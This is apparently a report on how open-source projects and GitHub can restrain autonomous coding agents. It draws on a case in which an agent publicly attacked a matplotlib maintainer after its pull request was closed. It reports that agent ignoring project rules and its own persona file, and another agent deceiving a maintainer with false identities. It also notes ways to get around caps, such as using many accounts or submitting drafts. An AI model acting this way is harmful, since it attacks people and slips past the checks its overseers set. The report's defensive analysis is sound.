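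Draft-only permission is the strongest of these because it works even when the operator pays no attention. But somebody has to post the agent's legitimate comments by hand, and an operator who wanted an autonomous contributor might not accept that. The website is easier to give up, because Rathbun's operator could have followed the agent's work just as well on a private page. The agent would still have accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping in its comment on the thread, but the public could not have opened the post it linked to.

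## Limits set by projects and hosting platforms

A project can refuse code from someone else's agent, lock a thread or block an account, but it can't install a filter on the agent itself. GitHub gave projects several new controls in 2026. Most limit who can open pull requests or how many they can open, which helps reduce the number of requests but does little about an agent that opens one request and then attacks the person who closes it.

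### What project rules ask of contributors

Matplotlib has tightened its rules on AI in stages. An older edition of its *Contributing guide* asked people to be wary of posting a language model's output as comments, because such comments tend to be formulaic. By November 2025, the project had banned such comments. It now also bars bots and agents from "directly interacting with the project", which includes commenting and opening issues or pull requests. People can still use AI to understand the code, look for ideas or translate a comment.

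On 23 February 2026, developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to adopt matplotlib's policy word for word. Jehudi (2026) suggested softer wording that would let NuttX ban people for low-value automated posts while "keeping the path open for good use".

LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools, and Ghostty, a terminal program created by Mitchell Hashimoto, also have detailed policies. The table draws on LLVM's policy, Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* and Hashimoto's 22 January 2026 announcement of stricter rules (mitchellh, 2026).

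| Rule | Matplotlib | LLVM | Ghostty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A field in the pull request form | A label on work with substantial AI content | All AI use, with the tool and how much it did |
| Human understanding | Contributors must understand the output and be able to solve the problem without AI | Contributors must review everything first and be able to answer questions | Contributors must be able to explain the code without AI |
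| Unattended agents | Banned, including from commenting | Banned, including from commenting | A person must review and edit AI text in issues and discussions |
| Choice of task | No AI-generated requests for beginner issues | No AI tools on beginner issues | AI only on issues the maintainers have accepted, except for maintainers |
| Penalty | Rejection, a ban or a report to GitHub | A request for justification, then a locked thread | Closure, and an immediate ban for bad AI content |

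LLVM adopted its policy after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, according to the project's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy's main test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that helps maintain build files, and will consider others individually, so an operator with a useful agent can ask permission first.

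The elementary project's *Generative AI Policy* bans all AI-generated contributions, including issues and documentation. NumPy's *AI Policy* allows AI-assisted code if the contributor understands it, but bars people from using AI to generate comments or descriptions automatically. NumPy's approach suits this problem well because an agent is far more likely to insult a maintainer in a comment than in a patch.

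A rule requiring human review doesn't cover everything an agent might write about someone. If an operator reads "Dana is protecting her turf" and approves it, the comment satisfies LLVM's AI policy. The project would have to address the remark through its code of conduct and apply that code to the operator, since banning the agent's account would affect only that account. A small project called Amsterdam took this approach after the matplotlib case. Its change, titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*, required "identifiable human participants" to submit all contributions and take full responsibility for them.

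These rules also depend on someone reading them. Matplotlib already required a human in the loop when Rathbun opened its pull request, and the agent promised only afterwards to "do better about reading project policies before contributing," Axios reported. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* mentions that maintainers are converging on agents.md, a file of instructions that many coding agents look for when they start work in a repository. An agent is more likely to see a ban there before it opens a pull request, but it may still ignore the ban, as Rathbun ignored parts of its own persona file.

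### GitHub's tools for comments and accounts

Most tools for moderating comments predate coding agents. Locking a thread stops everyone without write access to the repository from commenting on it. An old GitHub help page, *Encouraging positive contributions in your project*, recommended locking for "when flame wars break out". Locking also blocks people who have something useful to add, so it works best once the maintainers have explained their decision.

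Hiding a comment affects only that comment. According to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*, anyone with write access can hide a comment, and readers can still expand it. In April 2026, GitHub added "Low Quality" as a reason for hiding unhelpful comments that aren't spam or abuse (*New Low Quality option in the Hide comment menu*). "Abuse" is the better choice for a personal attack, because "Low Quality" makes it look like a badly written bug report.

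Organizations can also block an account. GitHub's *Blocking a user from your organization* explains that a block can be temporary and the moderator can close the account's open requests and hide its comments at the same time. Since October 2018, moderators have also been able to email the blocked user a link to the offending comment and the code of conduct. GitHub's *User blocking notifications* (2018) argued that a time-out works less well if the person doesn't know about it. If the account belongs to an unattended agent, the email may be the only message that reaches the operator, or the agent may read it and treat it as another rejection to respond to.

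An interaction limit restricts a whole repository for a time. When GitHub (2017) introduced these limits, they lasted 24 hours. They can now last up to six months, and GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes three settings:

- The mildest stops accounts less than 24 hours old from taking part, unless they have contributed before.
- The middle setting stops anyone who has never had a change merged into the repository's main branch.
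- The strictest stops everyone without write access.

Rathbun's account was ten days old when it opened its pull request, so the mildest setting would not have blocked it. The middle setting probably would have, since there is no sign that the agent had contributed to matplotlib before, but it would also have blocked every human newcomer.

Maintainers can report content to GitHub. GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam* says that owners, collaborators and prior contributors can report comments. An organization can also let contributors report disruptive comments directly to its maintainers, according to GitHub's *Moderating comments and conversations*. That would help someone like Demir, the student who warned about malware in a project where he had no role, if the project lets people in his position file reports.

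### The controls added in 2026

GitHub's newer tools deal mainly with the volume of contributions. On 13 February 2026, two days after Rathbun's post, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that maintainers could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators (people with write access). Outsiders can still comment on pull requests in a collaborators-only repository, so an agent that can't submit code there can still argue in the threads.

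On 17 June, GitHub introduced a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access can have open in a repository at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) notes that drafts don't count and that maintainers can exempt trusted contributors. Later that month, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced an option to limit who can open issues, including through Copilot. By August, organizations could set the pull request cap for all their repositories at once, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

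Since 16 July, repository administrators have also been able to archive a pull request. GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026) explains that archiving closes and locks the request and hides it from everyone but administrators. This works well for spam, but in a dispute like matplotlib's it would hide the maintainers' explanation along with the accusation. The only public version would then be on the agent's own website, where it found most of its support.

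### A cap, a waiting period and ten accounts

In an invented example, an operator's agent can write 20 pull requests a day for Dana's date library, and Dana closes each one a day after it arrives. With no rate limit, she gets 140 a week.

Suppose Dana's project allows each new account two open requests. The cap keeps her queue short, but the agent can open another request as soon as she closes one, so the faster she works, the more requests she gets. The agent can submit 14 a week if she closes each one in a day, but only two if she takes a week.

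A waiting period fixes this. Suppose that when Dana closes a request unmerged, the account can't use that place again for seven days. Each place then handles one request every eight days, and the number of requests a week is

accounts × cap × 7 ÷ (days open + days waiting)

For one account, that is 1 × 2 × 7 ÷ (1 + 7) = 1.75. If the operator has ten accounts, the cap alone achieves nothing.

| Rule | Requests a week from one account | Requests a week from ten accounts |
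|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 140 |
| Two open requests | 14 | 140 |
| Two open requests and a seven-day wait | 1.75 | 17.5 |

GitHub's cap has no waiting period. GitHub's terms allow a person only one free account and one machine account, so an operator with ten accounts would break them, but to enforce this, GitHub would have to discover that one person controlled them all. The operator could also have the agent submit drafts, which don't count towards the cap.

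A project that wants to avoid annoying regular contributors will choose a looser cap on open pull requests per user. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explains that GRASS, a geographic software project, set its cap at 20, when the maximum was 1,000. He exempted nobody so that the project would still have some protection if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

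An agent can also stay under every project's cap by spreading its requests across many projects. A maintainer replying to GitHub's *Maintainer Month Update* complained that GitHub shows no warning when an account logs "45 issues in 43 projects in a single day". The maintainer proposed a "High Activity" label for accounts that open more than about 30 issues or pull requests in a week. The label wouldn't block anyone, but it would have warned people before they spent up to half an hour explaining a mistake to a bot. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledged the gap and said the company was exploring limits across repositories.

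### Vouching for newcomers

Another approach is to admit contributors once someone trusts them. In February 2026, Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lists a project's trusted contributors in a text file. A maintainer adds newcomers to the file, and an automated check can close pull requests from anyone not on it. Projects can also use each other's lists, so a contributor whom one project trusts may not have to earn that trust again at another.

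Vouching makes extra accounts less useful, because the operator has to persuade somebody to trust each one. But an agent could earn trust with a few good patches and attack someone later. A shared list would also spread a bad decision to every project that uses it.

Vouch can record people a project has denounced as well as those it trusts, and a maintainer can add a reason. The list is a public record of judgments about named accounts, some of which belong to people. Anyone can check a reason such as "opened 30 pull requests in an hour", but "lazy spammer" is a characterization, and a project that objects to agents characterizing people should avoid doing it too.

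GitHub plans to automate some of this. Contributors could bypass a limit if they already had a merged pull request in the repository, an old enough account, or membership in the right organization. A merged pull request is the best of these signals because it at least shows that a maintainer once accepted the person's work. Account age is weaker, given the old dormant accounts that Datadog found.

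### Measured effects and the cost to newcomers

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after study of these controls. GitHub quotes maintainers of AutoGPT, Homebrew and OpenClaw praising the cap, but the company chose these testimonials. The OpenClaw maintainer said his project receives so many pull requests that it had to build its own bots to fight spam.

SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that about half of Ghostty's pull requests included an AI disclosure within weeks of the project requiring it. This figure, the only one available, shows that many contributors were willing to comply, but not how many used AI without admitting it or whether the rule reduced bad contributions. Hashimoto's stricter policy in January suggests that disclosure alone hadn't solved the problem.

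Disclosure may also put honest people at a disadvantage. Hashimoto said he doesn't need to put effort into helping if there is "just an AI on the other side". A contributor who knows this has a reason not to disclose using AI.

Nobody has measured how these controls affect human newcomers either, but some plainly burden them more than others. A cap of two open requests hardly affects a beginner, and matplotlib already asks first-time contributors to finish one request before opening another. A seven-day wait would frustrate someone whose first request was rejected for lacking a test, unless the project let them fix and reopen it. Accepting requests only from collaborators excludes beginners completely.

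Rules based on suspicion create a different risk, which is that maintainers can misjudge a contributor. Matplotlib's maintainers reject low-value contributions that they believe are AI-generated, but someone writing in a second language may sound formulaic or may have used AI to translate, which matplotlib allows. Impatience can also drive people away. Hashimoto recalled a contributor who left after harsh feedback on a poor pull request, and Hashimoto thought he would have been more patient ten years earlier.

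LLVM tries to offset this by automatically greeting new contributors, encouraging maintainers to spend time helping them, and banning the use of AI for beginner issues.

### What each control would have done in the matplotlib case

The table assumes that matplotlib had each control at the time, although GitHub hadn't yet released some of them. The "comments" are Rathbun's link to its post and the corrected version.

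| Control | Step it would have stopped | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A published ban on agents | None, unless the agent read and obeyed it | The whole sequence |
| Cap on open pull requests | None, because the agent opened only one | The whole sequence |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Opening the request | Comments in other threads, or a post about being shut out |
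| Vouching | Keeping the request open without a maintainer's approval | A post about the automatic closure |
| Interaction limit for people who hadn't contributed | Opening the request and commenting | A post about the limit |
| Lock at the moment of closure | Both comments | The post |
| Block at the moment of closure | Both comments from that account | The post, and comments from another account |
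| Hiding the comment | None, but fewer people might have followed the link | The post |
| Report to GitHub | None in time, but GitHub could later have removed the post from its servers | Copies, or a new site with another host |

None of these controls would have stopped the agent from publishing a page once it decided to, but those that act before a maintainer gets involved might have made a personal attack less likely. If an automated check closes the request, no maintainer's name appears next to the refusal, so the agent has no obvious person to research, although it could still look up who wrote the rule.

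A project could automatically lock every rejected request as soon as it is closed, which would have kept the link out of the thread. But this would also stop human contributors from asking why their request was rejected, which is what Shambaugh said the agent should have done. A project that locks threads on closure should therefore offer another place to appeal.

### Identifying agents and tracing their operators

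After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and said platforms should have to enforce them. He argued that people stay honest partly because others know whom to blame, and that this pressure is missing when an agent can't be traced.

Identification would require an account to disclose that software runs it. Disclosure would have helped Demir, who thought he was arguing with people, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, who already knew that Rathbun was an agent. It also depends on operators to comply, and someone planning to deceive a maintainer, as the Mythos 5 agent did with its two false identities, would not disclose.

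Traceability means being able to identify the person responsible for an account. The obvious objection is privacy. Many people contribute to open source under a pseudonym, some because of a hostile employer or government, or because someone has threatened them. A platform that requires agents' owners to prove who they are may end up asking everyone for identification, since it can't always tell which accounts belong to agents, and a database of those identities would be a target for thieves.

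A platform could publicly label an account as automated without naming its owner, and disclose the owner's identity only under a court order. This would protect operators from mass harassment while giving people who were harmed a way to bring a claim. However, the platform would still hold the data, and a government that wants to identify a critic can also obtain a court order.

A milder system would let operators prove that they control an agent's account while staying anonymous. When Shambaugh asked Rathbun's operator to come forward, he suggested that they send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A platform could use a similar check to make sure that somebody can be reached and can switch an agent off. This check would help stop an attack, but it wouldn't be enough for a lawsuit, and it wouldn't prove that the same person controlled the account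 when the post appeared.

Some liability already exists, since GitHub's terms make the owner of a machine account responsible for what the account does. But this is hard to enforce when nobody can find the owner, so there is a stronger case for some form of traceability than for new penalties.

Larson thought the companies behind generative AI should build better safeguards. Shambaugh agreed that safeguards matter, but pointed out that people can run open models on their own computers, where no company can intervene. Similarly, a platform such as GitHub could require agents' accounts to carry a label, but that rule wouldn't cover a blog that an operator hosts on a private server. GitHub's June roadmap included more limits on volume but no label for agents.

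### After an agent has named someone

A project should first save the evidence, because an agent can quickly edit or delete its own posts. Particle News' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack* noted that the commit containing Rathbun's post was still accessible after the page was gone. If an agent keeps its site in a public repository, copying the whole repository saves earlier versions too. A web archive also helps, because an independent copy is harder to dispute than a screenshot.

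Someone should then reply once, preferably not the person the agent attacked. The reply is mainly for human readers, so it should correct the factual errors and leave the agent's theories about motives alone. If an agent accused Dana of closing request 212 without explanation, another maintainer could write:

> The linked post is wrong about #212. Dana explained in her closing comment that we are replacing the date parser next month. Please keep comments about people out of this thread. Whoever runs this account can appeal through the contact in our code of conduct.

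A longer exchange takes up more of volunteers' time and gives the agent more to respond to. Shambaugh's long reply may have prompted the agent's apology, but the agent's operator may also have prompted it.

The maintainers can then lock the thread and leave the reply visible. Matplotlib did this only after the story had spread widely. Maintainers can also block the account and report the comment and the website, including the saved copies. If they want GitHub to keep the account as evidence, they should say so in the report, as Shambaugh did.

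The named person may also want corrections elsewhere. A request works best when it quotes each false statement and links to the record that disproves it, because an operator or editor can then fix the error without judging the whole dispute. Deleting a page can leave readers wondering whether the original story was true, as happened when Ars Technica withdrew its article. A dated correction on the same page avoids this and reaches anyone who follows an old link.
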